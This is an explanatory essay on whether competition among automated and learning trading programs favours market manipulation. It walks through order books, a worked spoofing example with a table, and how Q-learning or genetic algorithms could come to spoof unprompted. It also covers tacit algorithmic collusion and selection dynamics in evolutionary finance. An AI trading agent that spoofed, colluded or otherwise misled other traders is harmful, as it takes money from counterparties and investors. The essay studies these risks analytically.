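# Does competition among automated traders select for market manipulation?

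## What do manipulation, deception and selection mean in an automated market?

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell financial assets, and decide the timing, price and quantity of each trade within limits that people set. It developed alongside electronic exchanges. Aldridge (2026) writes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s. A market maker stands ready both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. Aldridge describes software agents built on large language models as the latest wave of automation.

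Market manipulation means trading, placing orders or publishing information in a way that moves prices or beliefs by giving a false picture of supply, demand or value. People who studied it could long assume that the manipulator was a person who wanted to fool other traders. That assumption is less safe with learning agents, which are programs that change their trading rules according to the rewards they receive. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) warns that because such programs pursue reward with no explicit grasp of economics or regulation, they may learn to trade in ways that are both profitable and manipulative.

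If that is right, competition among traders might produce manipulation that no designer wants. Discussions of this possibility often conflate three claims: that a program can find manipulation by itself, that competition makes manipulation spread once some program has found it, and, most boldly, that this has already happened in live markets. Evidence for one claim can be weak evidence for the others.

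### The order book

Much of the manipulation in question works through the order book, which lists the waiting offers to buy and sell an asset by price and quantity. According to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010), more than half of the world's financial markets use one. Each order states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If the order matches an offer already in the book, it trades at once and is called a market order. Otherwise, it waits in the book as a limit order until somebody trades against it or its owner cancels it. Cancelling is routine, since the owner may no longer want to trade at that price.

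A waiting order to buy is a bid and a waiting order to sell is an ask. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread, and the midpoint of the two often serves as "the price" between trades. Most continuous order books fill the best-priced orders first and, at equal prices, the earliest first.

Gould and colleagues give an example of a small order book with a best bid of 1.50 dollars and a best ask of 1.53, so the midpoint is 1.515. If a buyer orders three units at up to 1.55, the order buys everything on offer at 1.53. The best ask becomes 1.54, and the midpoint rises to 1.52. If the buyer instead bids 1.51 for the three units, nothing trades, because nobody is willing to sell that low. But the best bid is now 1.51, so the midpoint again rises to 1.52. The unfilled bid moves the midpoint by the same half cent as the purchase, but the buyer has spent nothing and can still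 withdraw it.

A bid at 1.48, below the best bid, changes none of these numbers. It only makes the book look deeper on the buying side.

Price response is the change in market price caused by a trader's own orders or trades. Most early research looked at the response to market orders. *The price impact of order book events* (2009) also measured limit orders and cancellations, and related all three to later price changes. When a stock's tick, the smallest price step the exchange allows, is large, a model that gives every event a fixed and permanent effect fits the data well. For small-tick stocks, the model needs an extra term that depends on the recent flow of orders. Limit orders and cancellations therefore move prices too, and they cost far less than trades.

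### A spoof, step by step

Spoofing is placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before they execute, in order to mislead others about supply or demand. For example, suppose a trader has just bought 1,000 shares at $100.02, and the best bid is $100.02 and the best ask is $100.04. Selling the shares immediately at the best bid would earn nothing. The trader instead displays bids for 20,000 shares at $100.01 and $100.00, just below the best bid. Other traders think a large buyer has arrived and raise their quotes until the best bid is $100.06. The trader then sells the 1,000 shares at that price and cancels the bids for 20,000, making a profit of 1,000 × $0.04 = $40 before fees.

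| Step | Best bid | Best ask | False bids on display | Shares held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader buys 1,000 shares | 100.02 | 100.04 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Trader displays large bids | 100.02 | 100.04 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Other traders raise their quotes | 100.06 | 100.08 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Trader sells at the best bid | 100.06 | 100.08 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Trader cancels, quotes fall back | 100.02 | 100.04 | 0 | 0 |

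The false bids sit behind the best bid, so they do not move any quote directly. The whole four-cent rise comes from what other traders infer from them. *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation* (Wang, 2023) gives an example in which the quantity one cent below the best bid jumps from 2 to 202. The jump changes the behaviour of traders who use the order book to estimate how likely an order is to trade. It cannot directly mislead traders who rely on their own valuation of the asset, because they do not look at that part of the book.

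Whoever paid 100.06 now owns shares for which the best bid is 100.02, and is down by the amount the trader gained. The trader could have made 20 of the 40 dollars honestly by offering the shares at 100.04, if a buyer had accepted. The scheme is also risky because the false bids are binding while they are displayed. If a big seller fills all 20,000 shares and the price then drops five cents, the trader loses about 1,000 dollars, which is the profit from 25 successful rounds.

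### Other kinds of manipulation, and collusion

Layering is spoofing with the false orders spread over several price levels. In a pump-and-dump, a trader buys an asset, drives up its price with further buying or misleading good news, and sells to the people this attracts. Benchmark manipulation is trading to push a reference price, such as a closing or settlement price, because other contracts pay out according to it. Wash trading is trading with oneself or an accomplice to create the appearance of activity without any real change in ownership or risk.

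Outward behaviour alone rarely settles whether a practice is manipulation. The European Union's list of warning signs, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2021), includes nearly all of these practices, and its entry on layering and spoofing refers to orders "with no intention to be executed". The recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2015), which contains the list, add that the listed practices are not in themselves manipulation, since a trader may have legitimate reasons for them. An April 2026 amendment, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), keeps the reference to intention. Intention is a sensible thing to look for in a person, but it is unclear where one would look for it in a program whose rule came out of training.

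Tacit collusion is a different problem, in which traders' profits stay above the competitive level without agreement or communication. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) finds that learning programs with private information can sustain such profits in a simulated market. According to Goldstein's (2026) summary, they do this by learning to trade less aggressively against each other.

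A toy example shows how two traders can both earn more by buying less. Both know that an asset is worth 12 dollars more than its current price. Each unit they buy raises the price by one dollar, and both pay the final price for all their units. If each buys the amount that earns it the most given what the other buys, each buys 4 units. The price rises by 8 dollars, which leaves a profit of 4 dollars per unit, so each earns 4 × 4 = 16 dollars. If each buys only 3 units, the price rises by 6 dollars and each earns 3 × 6 = 18 dollars.

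Every order here is genuine, in that its owner wants it to trade and it moves the price toward the asset's value. Other people are worse off because the price stops 6 dollars short of that value, whereas competition would have brought it within 4. Something must sustain the traders' restraint, since either could raise its profit to 20.25 dollars by buying 4.5 units while the other still buys 3. A surveillance system that searches for misleading orders would find none. Evidence that programs collude is therefore not automatically evidence that they deceive, though both can harm the market.

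### Deception without a deceiver

In ordinary speech, deceiving someone involves wanting to mislead them. Biologists had to drop that requirement. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) discusses fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, whose females imitate the mating flash of another genus, attract its males and eat them. The females clearly deceive the males without having any theory of what the males believe.

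*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adapts a definition from research on animal signals to AI. A signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. A receiver registers something, Y, from the sender.
2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and that would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is not in fact the case.

In the spoofing example, Y is the display of bids for 20,000 shares, X is that somebody wants to buy 20,000 shares near this price, and the response is to raise quotes. The definition does not depend on what the sender wanted, but it does require that the sender benefit, which excludes simple errors. A faulty program that posts and withdraws huge bids at random and gains nothing from it may mislead many traders, but under this definition it does not deceive them.

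Artiga and Paternotte reject the benefit requirement. They require instead that misleading be the behaviour's function, meaning that its past success at misleading explains why it persists. The two approaches will nearly always agree about trading programs, since a trading rule usually stays in use because it is profitable. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, also set intention aside, but they require the receiver's belief to differ from the signaler's belief. That fits a language model better than a program consisting of a table of numbers, which has no obvious beliefs to compare with. The 2021 version compares the receiver's belief with the facts, and is easier to apply to an order book.

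Functional deception is behaviour that persists because it misleads others to the actor's gain, whether or not anyone intends it. Researchers can test for it in a simulation by continuing to train the same program in a copy of the market where the other traders ignore the depth of the order book. If the large bids stop being profitable and the program abandons them, they had persisted because they misled others. If the program keeps posting and cancelling them for another reason, such as adjusting to news as a market maker, they were probably not deceptive. This test is close to impossible to run in live markets.

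Designer intent, the purpose of the people who build, train or deploy a program, is separate from functional deception. A programmer who deliberately writes a spoofing routine intends the deception, but a program can also come to spoof when its designers asked only for profit. In an intermediate case, which may be the most realistic, nobody designs the deception but a manager chooses to keep it. The manager notices that the best-earning program posts and cancels very large bids, has a fair idea why that is profitable, and leaves it running.

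### Four channels of selection

Selection is any process by which strategies that earn more become more common. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from competitive pressure, which can exist even when nothing can adapt. For example, ten fixed programs that chase the same trades compete with each other, but there is selection among them only if their number, size or rules can change.

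Selection can work through at least four channels in financial markets. The simplest is the flow of capital. A strategy that earns more has more to reinvest, and outside investors add money to it, so its orders make up a growing share of the market even if nobody copies it.

Firms also copy each other. Employees take what they know to their next job, and rivals try to work out from public data what a successful trader is doing. A firm that loses money for long enough closes, and its programs stop running.

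Selection also happens inside a single firm, when it chooses among candidate programs. A trading desk might test 200 variants, rank them by Sharpe ratio (average return, usually minus the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of returns) and deploy the best five without anyone knowing why they did well. Whether this process can favor manipulation depends on the test. Many tests replay historical prices, which cannot respond to a new order, so a false bid fools no one and earns nothing. Manipulation can score well only in live trading or in a simulation whose other traders react.

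The last channel is reward-driven training, which changes the rule inside one program. Hammond and colleagues compare training to the growth of a single organism. In their comparison, developers, users and regulators act like natural selection when they choose which systems to keep, copy or ban. The two processes can favor different behavior. For example, training may teach a program to spoof, and the firm may then delete it.

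### How a program can arrive at a spoof

Two training methods come up again and again in this research. Both reward profit, and neither needs any notion of what other traders believe.

A genetic algorithm imitates breeding. It starts with a population of trading rules, each a short list of numbers, and lets every rule trade for a while. It then throws out the rules that earned least and makes new ones by mixing the numbers of the survivors (crossover) and changing a few numbers at random (mutation). It repeats this cycle, often for many generations.

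Suppose each rule has three numbers: the size of its bid, how far the bid sits below the best bid, and how long it waits before cancelling. One surviving rule bids for 500 shares, one cent below the best bid, and cancels after 30 seconds. Another bids for 20,000 shares, ten cents below, and cancels after one second. Neither would fool many people, since the first bid is small and the second is far from the best bid. But crossover can produce a child that bids for 20,000 shares, one cent below the best bid, and cancels after one second. If other traders react as they did in the spoofing example, this child will out-earn both parents and have many descendants, even though the designer supplied only three harmless-looking numbers and a score.

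Q-learning works on one program at a time. It keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation and, as Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe it, improves those estimates step by step. After each action the program applies this update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the program's current estimate for action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward that followed, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the program's estimate for the best action in $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience shifts the old estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The simulated traders of Dou and colleagues face the same kind of problem, in which the value of a trade is its expected profit now plus the discounted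 value of what comes after.

Return to the trader with 1,000 shares, and let a program with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ take the trader's place. Its estimate for "display large bids" is 10 dollars. It tries the action and receives nothing, because displaying bids earns no money. But other traders raise their quotes, and in this new situation the program already has an estimate of 40 dollars for selling. The new estimate for displaying large bids is

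$$10 + 0.1 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 40 - 10) = 12.6$$

The program has begun to credit the false bids with part of the value of the sale they made possible. Suppose the honest alternative, offering the shares at 100.04 for a profit of 20 dollars one step later, has an estimate of 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the same sequence keeps repeating, three more updates raise the estimate for "display large bids" to about 18.9, and from then on the program ranks it above the honest offer, although it stores no information that anyone has been fooled.

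In this two-step version, the program learns to spoof only if it meets two conditions. It must sometimes try actions that look inferior, because displaying false bids initially looks worse than the honest alternative. Most learning programs do this deliberately, at random. It must also give weight to future rewards. With $\gamma = 0$, the update would have been 10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 9, and the estimate would have kept falling, because the false bids themselves earn nothing.

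Watkins and Dayan also proved that Q-learning converges on the best course of action when the odds of what happens next depend only on the current situation and action. In a market full of other learning programs, those odds shift as the other programs change their responses, so a Q-learner has no general guarantee of finding the most profitable strategy, manipulative or otherwise.

### What a "yes" would require

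Competition can produce manipulation that nobody intended only if four conditions all hold. Manipulative variants must arise without anyone deliberately introducing them. They must earn more than the honest alternatives after fees, failed attempts and fines. Their success must make them more common through at least one of the four channels. Finally, nothing can remove them faster than they spread.

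The removal rate can determine whether manipulative strategies spread. Suppose they grow 5 percent a month faster than honest ones, and that exchanges, regulators and firms' own compliance staff shut down 3 percent of them each month. Relative to honest strategies, they then multiply by 1.05 × 0.97, or about 1.02, every month, and they spread. If the monthly removal rate is 6 percent, the factor is about 0.99 and they slowly die out, although each one that survives is as profitable as before. The 5 percent advantage is also unlikely to stay constant, because false bids work only on traders who trust the order book, and traders who keep losing money that way have a reason to stop trusting it.

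Most of the available evidence bears on only some of these conditions. A simulation in which a program comes to spoof shows that manipulative variants can arise and can profit against the traders in that simulation, but not whether they would spread. The conviction of a trader who ordered a spoofing program is good evidence that somebody expected spoofing to be profitable in a real market, but that program's designer intended it to spoof. In live markets, it is probably hardest to establish that manipulation arose unplanned, because outsiders can at best see a program's orders, not what its designers wanted.

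## Does competition reward the most profitable trading strategies, and how fast?

A manipulative strategy that earns more than its honest rivals will spread only if higher earnings bring it more capital, more imitators or a longer life. Economists have long argued that they do. In "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950), Armen Alchian argued that firms that happen to make a profit survive and attract imitators, whatever their owners intended, so a practice can prevail without anyone having planned it well. Milton Friedman (1953) applied similar reasoning to speculators, arguing that those who push prices away from value must on the whole buy high and sell low, and so run out of money.

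If Friedman's argument is right, markets seem to have some protection against manipulation, because distorting a price is expensive. But the argument assumes that speculators move prices by buying and selling. A spoofer raises the price with bids that are never filled, and trades only to sell at the higher price.

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that wealth flows to the traders with the most accurate beliefs, until prices reflect those beliefs. Blume and Easley, who worked out when the claim is true, call it an old Chicago School argument in *The Market Organism* (2006) and think the usual attribution to Friedman is mistaken.

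### When accurate traders win

In their simplest example, either A or B happens in each period. One security pays a dollar if A happens, and another pays a dollar if B happens. Each trader divides an investment between the two securities according to a private estimate of the odds. The price of each security then equals the average of the traders' estimates, weighted by their wealth.

Suppose that A's true probability is 60 percent. One trader knows this, another thinks it is 50 percent, and they start out equally rich. Each time A happens, the accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Each time B happens, it shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 100 periods with 60 As and 40 Bs, the accurate trader is 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, times as rich as the other. Eventually the accurate trader owns nearly everything and the price of the first security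 approaches 60 cents. This takes a while, and after 100 periods the mistaken trader still has roughly an 18 percent chance of being ahead through luck.

If nobody has the odds right, the trader who comes closest takes over, and prices stay wrong. Accuracy is also only half of what matters. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

$$s_i = \log \beta_i - I(\rho_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ measures patience and $I(\rho_i)$ measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. In the example, $\beta_i$ is the share of wealth that a trader reinvests each period, and the mistaken trader's error costs about 0.02. If the accurate trader reinvests 96 percent and the mistaken one 99 percent, their indices are about −0.041 and −0.030, so the mistaken trader ends up with the money.

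These results require complete markets, where traders can buy a claim on every possible future event, and an economy whose total resources stay within fixed bounds. Alvaro Sandroni (2000) had similarly concluded that in complete markets, among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately come to dominate. But *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), also by Blume and Easley, shows that the hypothesis fails in incomplete markets, where traders' attitudes to risk can decide who survives. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that bounded resources can be replaced by a limit on how strongly traders avoid risking a given fraction of their wealth, and that the hypothesis does not extend much further. Real markets are incomplete, so the theorems are best treated as describing one force among several.

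*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) applies the same reasoning to learning algorithms. It measures an algorithm's regret, which is how far the logarithm of its wealth falls short of what the best fixed investment rule would have achieved in hindsight. An algorithm survives if and only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. Computer scientists usually consider an algorithm good if its regret per period shrinks toward zero, but such an algorithm can still lose its entire market share to a Bayesian learner. A Bayesian learner weights candidate models by how well they have predicted so far, and it wins this contest if the true model is among the candidates. If even the closest candidate is slightly wrong, the Bayesian learner loses its entire share instead.

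So in the long run, a small persistent advantage decides which traders prevail. But we can't infer much from these theorems about whether a slight edge from manipulation would doom honest firms, because Easley and colleagues, like most of the economists before them, assume that traders ignore their own effect on prices, and manipulators rely on that effect.

### Fast growth without good judgment

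Selection can also favor traders who act on mistaken beliefs, known as noise traders. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues studied noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary. They found that these traders can earn higher expected returns than equally cautious rational investors, and can be nearly certain to end up with a high share of all wealth, even though they take too much risk and spend more. The result holds only if the noise traders do not affect prices.

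A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a stock returns 6 percentage points a year more than a safe bond, with a volatility of 20 percent. An investor who keeps a fraction $x$ of wealth in the stock can expect long-run growth, over and above the bond's return, of about

$$0.06x - 0.02x^2$$

per year. A cautious investor who judges the risk correctly puts half in the stock and gains 2.5 percent a year. Another investor is just as cautious but thinks the variance is half its true size, and so puts everything in the stock and gains 4 percent. After a century the second investor is typically about 4.5 times as rich as the first. Much larger mistakes are ruinous, since growth peaks at $x = 1.5$ and falls to zero at $x = 3$.

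The Kelly rule is to choose the fraction that maximizes long-run growth, which here is 1.5. Igor Evstigneev, Thorsten Hens and Klaus Reiner Schenk-Hoppé made a related rule central to evolutionary finance, which studies competition among trading rules without assuming that anyone behaves rationally. In their basic models, an investor who divides wealth among assets in proportion to each asset's expected share of total dividends drives out investors who follow any other fixed rule. This result holds even in incomplete markets, but it requires that dividends follow a stable random process, everyone reinvests at the same rate, and nobody borrows or sells short.

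The ban on borrowing matters. In *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020) simulated a market with a Kelly investor that could borrow. The investor usually survived for a long time, but it could go bankrupt if prices rose for years, leading it to borrow heavily, and then suddenly dropped.

### Strategies as species

In the results so far, one kind of trader usually takes over, but Farmer's market ecology allows many kinds to coexist. Farmer and Lo, in *Frontiers of finance*, compare a trading strategy to a species and the capital invested in it to the species' population. A strategy's performance depends on which other strategies are in use and how much money is invested in each.

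In *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, Farmer explains why strategies tend to limit themselves. Traders' own orders move the price against them. The gains from trading on a price pattern grow in proportion to the amount invested, but the cost of moving the price grows with the square of that amount, so total profit peaks and then falls. A single trader who maximizes profit removes about half of the pattern. In the simplest version of the calculation, $N$ independent traders doing the same leave $1/(N+1)$ of it, so nine traders leave a tenth. A trader who keeps reinvesting without regard to the cost of moving the price removes the whole pattern and the profit from it.

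The model of Scholl and colleagues puts three strategies in a market with one stock and one bond. Value investors estimate what the stock is worth from its dividends and buy when it is cheap. Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Noise traders act mostly at random, with a slight preference for buying cheaply. The capital $W$ behind each strategy changes according to

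$$W(t+1) = (1 + f \times \text{return}) \times W(t)$$

The number $f$ is the reinvestment rate. If a strategy has 100 million dollars and earns 10 percent, it will have 110 million in the next period if $f = 1$ and 130 million if $f = 3$. The extra 20 million comes from outside investors. After a 10 percent loss, it would have 90 million if $f = 1$ and 70 million if $f = 3$.

The average returns of value investing and trend following fall as more capital is invested in them. At one mix, with about 43 percent of the capital in noise trading, 34 percent in value investing and 23 percent in trend following, all three strategies earn about 2.05 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for simply holding the stock. Averaged over many runs, most starting mixes drift toward this one, as the theory of efficient markets would predict.

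Single runs, by contrast, wander, and after 200 simulated years the shares of capital were often more than 20 percent away from the balanced mix. Making capital respond faster by raising $f$ hardly helped. The speed of approach was roughly the same for $f$ between 0.1 and 3, and at $f = 5$ one of the funds almost always went bankrupt. More erratic noise trading slowed the approach considerably. The approach is slow because returns are too noisy to show which strategy is better.

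These shifts in capital affect prices. In one 200-year simulation, the capital behind the three strategies accounted for 79 percent of the variation in volatility, and the worst bursts came when value investors suddenly lost money. Competition can evidently make a market malfunction even when no trader misleads another.

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, finds that different types of trader coexist in a much simpler model, which has only disciplined traders and traders who follow emotions or rules of thumb. Zhang assumes that disciplined traders profit from the others' mistakes but also help them by making it easier to trade at sensible prices. Each type therefore does best when it is rare. With Zhang's example numbers, the market always settles at 37.5 percent disciplined traders.

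Automation makes disciplined trading cheaper, which raises the share of disciplined traders, but the other traders disappear only when the cost advantage passes a threshold. Their survival matters for manipulation because a manipulator needs somebody to mislead. If each type instead harms the other, the market tips toward whichever type is common enough at the start. Zhang has no data to show which case is closer to reality.

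### How long it takes to recognize a better strategy

A short formula explains much of the slowness. Suppose that one strategy's Sharpe ratio exceeds another's by $\Delta S$. The better strategy's expected lead grows in proportion to time, while the random part of the difference grows only with the square root of time. After $t$ years, the lead is therefore about $\Delta S \sqrt{t}$ standard deviations. An observer who wants it to reach $s$ standard deviations must wait

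$$\tau = \left(\frac{s}{\Delta S}\right)^2$$

years. A common choice is $s = 2$, since luck alone produces a lead that large only about 2 percent of the time.

| Advantage in Sharpe ratio | Time to confirm it at s = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 years |
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 4 | 3 months |
| 10 | about 2 weeks |

Scholl and colleagues put the Sharpe ratio of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at roughly 0.5. A fund with a ratio of 0.6 is a fifth higher, which is worth a lot of money over a lifetime, but a lifetime is too short to be sure that the fund is better.

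Capital then needs time to move to the profitable strategies. Farmer calculates that a fund earning 25 percent a year takes about ten years to grow tenfold through reinvestment alone, and 30 years to grow from a million dollars to a billion. If outside investors help it double every year, it gets from a million to a billion in ten years. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2008) estimates that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of one needs at least eight years: four to discover that it works and another four to build the live record investors want to see.

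They also present some of the little empirical evidence on this, from two price-predicting signals developed by Prediction Company, a trading firm where Farmer worked. The correlation between the first signal and stock prices two weeks later fell from about 14 percent in 1975 to about 4 percent in 1998, when it was still strong enough to trade on. The second signal became available in 1983 after a change in reporting rules, then improved for more than a decade. Two signals from one firm are not a representative sample, but they fit the slow timescale.

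When many strategies compete, some will also look profitable by luck. A worthless strategy has about a 2.3 percent chance of passing the two-standard-deviation test. If a trading desk tests 200 independent worthless variants, there is about a 99 percent chance that at least one passes, and on average between four and five will. A desk that deploys the five with the best records could fill nearly every slot with worthless strategies.

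All of this suggests that selection among slow strategies is weak. Fast strategies are another matter, because the evidence comes from the number of independent trades, and a fast program can make thousands of them in a year. Take the earlier spoofing example, with its gain of 40 dollars per success and loss of 1,000 per failure. Suppose it fails 1 percent of the time. The average profit is then

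$$0.99 \times 40 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 29.60$$

dollars per round, with a standard deviation of about 103 dollars. The average is 0.286 standard deviations, so confirming that the scheme makes money takes (2/0.286)², or about 49, rounds. At ten rounds a day, the firm would know within a week.

A market maker with the same pattern of gains and losses would learn equally fast whether its strategy was profitable, so dishonesty itself gives no advantage here. The calculation also assumes that rounds are independent and that other traders do not change their behavior. Still, if a manipulative strategy is fast and its gains are steady, the centuries in the simulations by Scholl and colleagues are not evidence that it would spread slowly.

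Manipulation would probably spread more through choices inside firms and copying between them than through outside investment. A firm can act on a week of its own trading data, whereas Farmer's rule of thumb is that outside investors want a five-year track record. Fast strategies also tend to reach Farmer's limit on size early, because a few seconds of trading can yield only limited profit.

### Returns that fake skill

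The detection-time formula assumes that returns follow a bell curve. Returns from a strategy with many small gains and rare large losses do not, and such a strategy can look excellent until its first loss. If the spoofing scheme failed 5 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, it would lose an average of 12 dollars a round, but it would still have about an 8 percent chance of no failures in its first 49 rounds.

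Foster and Young (2008), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, showed that fund managers can produce such a record on purpose. Suppose a manager with no skill holds $100 million of investors' money in safe bonds, and ignore the interest. The manager sells options that, like insurance, pay out $110 million if some rare market event happens within the year. If the event has a 1 in 11 chance, a fair price for the options is $10 million. Usually the event does not happen, and the fund reports a 10 percent gain. If it does, the option buyers get all $110 million and the investors get nothing.

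The strategy earns zero on average, but the chance of five good years in a row is (10/11)⁵, or 62 percent. During those years the fund gains 10 percent every year with no visible volatility, so its measured Sharpe ratio is higher than any honest fund's. If the manager keeps a fifth of the gains, he or she collects a fee of 2 million dollars in the first good year. Since the strategy creates no value, the fees come entirely from the investors' money.

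Foster and Young proved that if a fee structure has no penalties for poor performance, unskilled managers can earn at least as much in fees per dollar of expected returns as the most skilled managers. According to their later paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, postponing bonuses or taking them back after losses will not eliminate the problem unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies. No pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

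The manager in this story knows what is going on, but selection can produce the same result without anyone knowing. A desk that ranks programs by Sharpe ratio over a calm period will tend to pick those with hidden tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss, even if neither the desk nor the programs detect it. If the programs stay in use because their records mislead the people who allocate capital, this is functional deception, although its victims are investors and not other traders.

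Penalties for manipulation can be a hidden tail risk too. Suppose a spoofing program earns $1 million a year but has a 5 percent chance each year of drawing a $30 million fine. It loses $500,000 a year on average, so a firm that counted the risk properly would shut it down. Yet it has a 77 percent chance of going five years without a fine, and until it is fined it looks like one of the firm's better programs. Manipulation may therefore spread even when it loses money on average, if it appears profitable for long enough.

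### Selection among modern trading programs

Most of the older models have two or three simple strategies. *FinEvo* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with 20 types of trader, including fixed rules, neural networks that forecast prices, learning agents, and agents that use a small OpenAI language model to read the news. The types adapt as they trade, and their shares of the population change through selection, innovation and random shocks. Selection increases the share of types with above-average payoffs. Innovation pulls the shares toward a randomly drawn mix, which represents experimentation and social influence.

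The researchers ran each configuration 128 times and also removed the forces one at a time. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of the types' shares, which gives 0.05 if 20 types are equally common and 1 if only one type remains.

| Version of FinEvo | Concentration | Average share of the largest type |
|---|---|---|
| All three forces | 0.189 | 34% |
| No selection | 0.081 | 7% |
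| No innovation | 0.477 | 53% |
| No random shocks | 0.245 | 38% |

Stronger selection also raised concentration. This is not very surprising, because the researchers programmed successful types to grow and chose how strong that effect would be. For the same reason, the runs cannot be used to estimate how strong selection is in real markets.

A strategy's success depended heavily on circumstances. After a large positive news shock, the population became more diverse, while after a negative one, agents built on language models came to dominate. Rising markets favored a few strategies, and success was spread more widely in falling markets. A manipulative program that does well against one set of rivals might therefore do badly against another. But the innovation term implies that if firms keep experimenting, they can keep reintroducing a strategy that losses or regulators have already driven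 out.

FinEvo does not test either possibility for spoofing. Its traders can buy or sell at the market price, post limit orders or hold, but cancelling an order is not a listed action. Most of the other models leave even less room for false signals. Traders in the selection theorems do not try to move prices, and those in Scholl and colleagues' model respond to prices and dividends, which nobody can fake with an order that never trades. These models show how selection works, but not that it favors deception. Only Foster and Young's model includes deceivers, and they never need to fool another trader.

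## When does deceiving other traders pay?

Spoofing depends on traders who trust the order book. Their trust is reasonable because most bids are genuine, and a trader who notices a large waiting bid early can often buy before the price rises. But victims can learn to ignore the book, so spoofing should earn less as it becomes more common. Competition can sustain spoofing only if enough traders keep trusting the book despite it.

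### How a rational investor can be fooled

Manipulators who buy and sell real shares will tend to buy high and sell low, according to Friedman's objection. *Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) calls this the unraveling problem. But Allen and Gale (1992) showed that an uninformed speculator can profit just by buying and then selling, even if everyone else is rational, as long as investors think the speculator might know something.

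Zhao, Li and Xu give a numerical example of the model in *Does Securities Regulation Matter?* A stock is worth either 10 or 12 dollars. Half the time, news about the company is coming, and a large informed trader buys shares ahead of it. The news is equally likely to be good or bad. Bad news comes out on date 2 and good news on date 3. If there is no news, the stock is worth 10 dollars, and about 1 percent of the time a manipulator enters and buys exactly as many shares as the informed trader would have. Investors see a large buyer but cannot tell whether it is the informed trader or the manipulator.

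The large trader buys at $10.87. If date 2 passes without bad news, investors conclude that good news is probably coming, and the large trader can sell at $11.89. A manipulator makes $1.02 per share, and the investors who bought the shares end up with stock worth $10 per share.

The investors are acting rationally. When there is a large buyer and no bad news, the chance that the stock is worth 12 is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.02), or 96 percent. The manipulator profits from the remaining 4 percent of cases.

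Imitating informed traders works only while manipulators are rare. The informed trader gains 1.02 per share on good news and loses 0.87 on bad news, for an average profit of 7.5 cents. If manipulators were as common as informed traders and investors did not mind risk, the large trader would buy at 10.50 and sell at about 10.67 after a quiet date 2. The informed trader would then gain 17 cents or lose 50 with equal odds, and would do better to stay out. Without informed traders, investors would learn nothing from a large purchase, and manipulators would have no one to imitate.

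Other models drop some of these assumptions. In *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information* (Allen and Gorton, 1991), buyers can usually choose when to trade, while some sellers need cash immediately. A purchase is therefore more likely than a sale to come from an informed trader, so it moves the price more, and a trader with no information can profit by buying and then selling. In *Informed Manipulation* (Chakraborty and Yılmaz, 2002), the informed traders themselves manipulate the market in every equilibrium, provided other market participants are unsure whether an informed trader exists and there are enough rounds of trading.

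Aggarwal and Wu find that a market can be easier to manipulate when more traders are seeking information. In their model, these traders try to infer from prices and volume whether an informed trader is buying, then compete for the same shares, which lets a manipulator sell at a better price. They also collected 142 manipulation cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued between 1990 and 2001. Prices were higher when the manipulators sold than when they bought, so the unraveling problem did not stop these manipulators. But the sample contains only people who got caught, and most cases involved rumors or wash trades as well as ordinary buying.

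Some historical evidence suggests that manipulation can be profitable in theory but still be a minor problem in a particular market. *Market Manipulation* examines the stock pools of the 1920s, groups of investors who traded a stock together and whose activity prompted America's anti-manipulation rules. The pools produced unusual trading volume but only modest short-run price increases, and the study finds no evidence that they harmed small investors.

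### Spoofing when everybody knows about it

Spoofers avoid the unraveling problem because their false orders are not meant to trade. In *Spoofing in Equilibrium*, Williams and Skrzypacz (2021) argue that even traders who know spoofers exist don't just ignore suspicious orders, because they cannot tell which orders to ignore.

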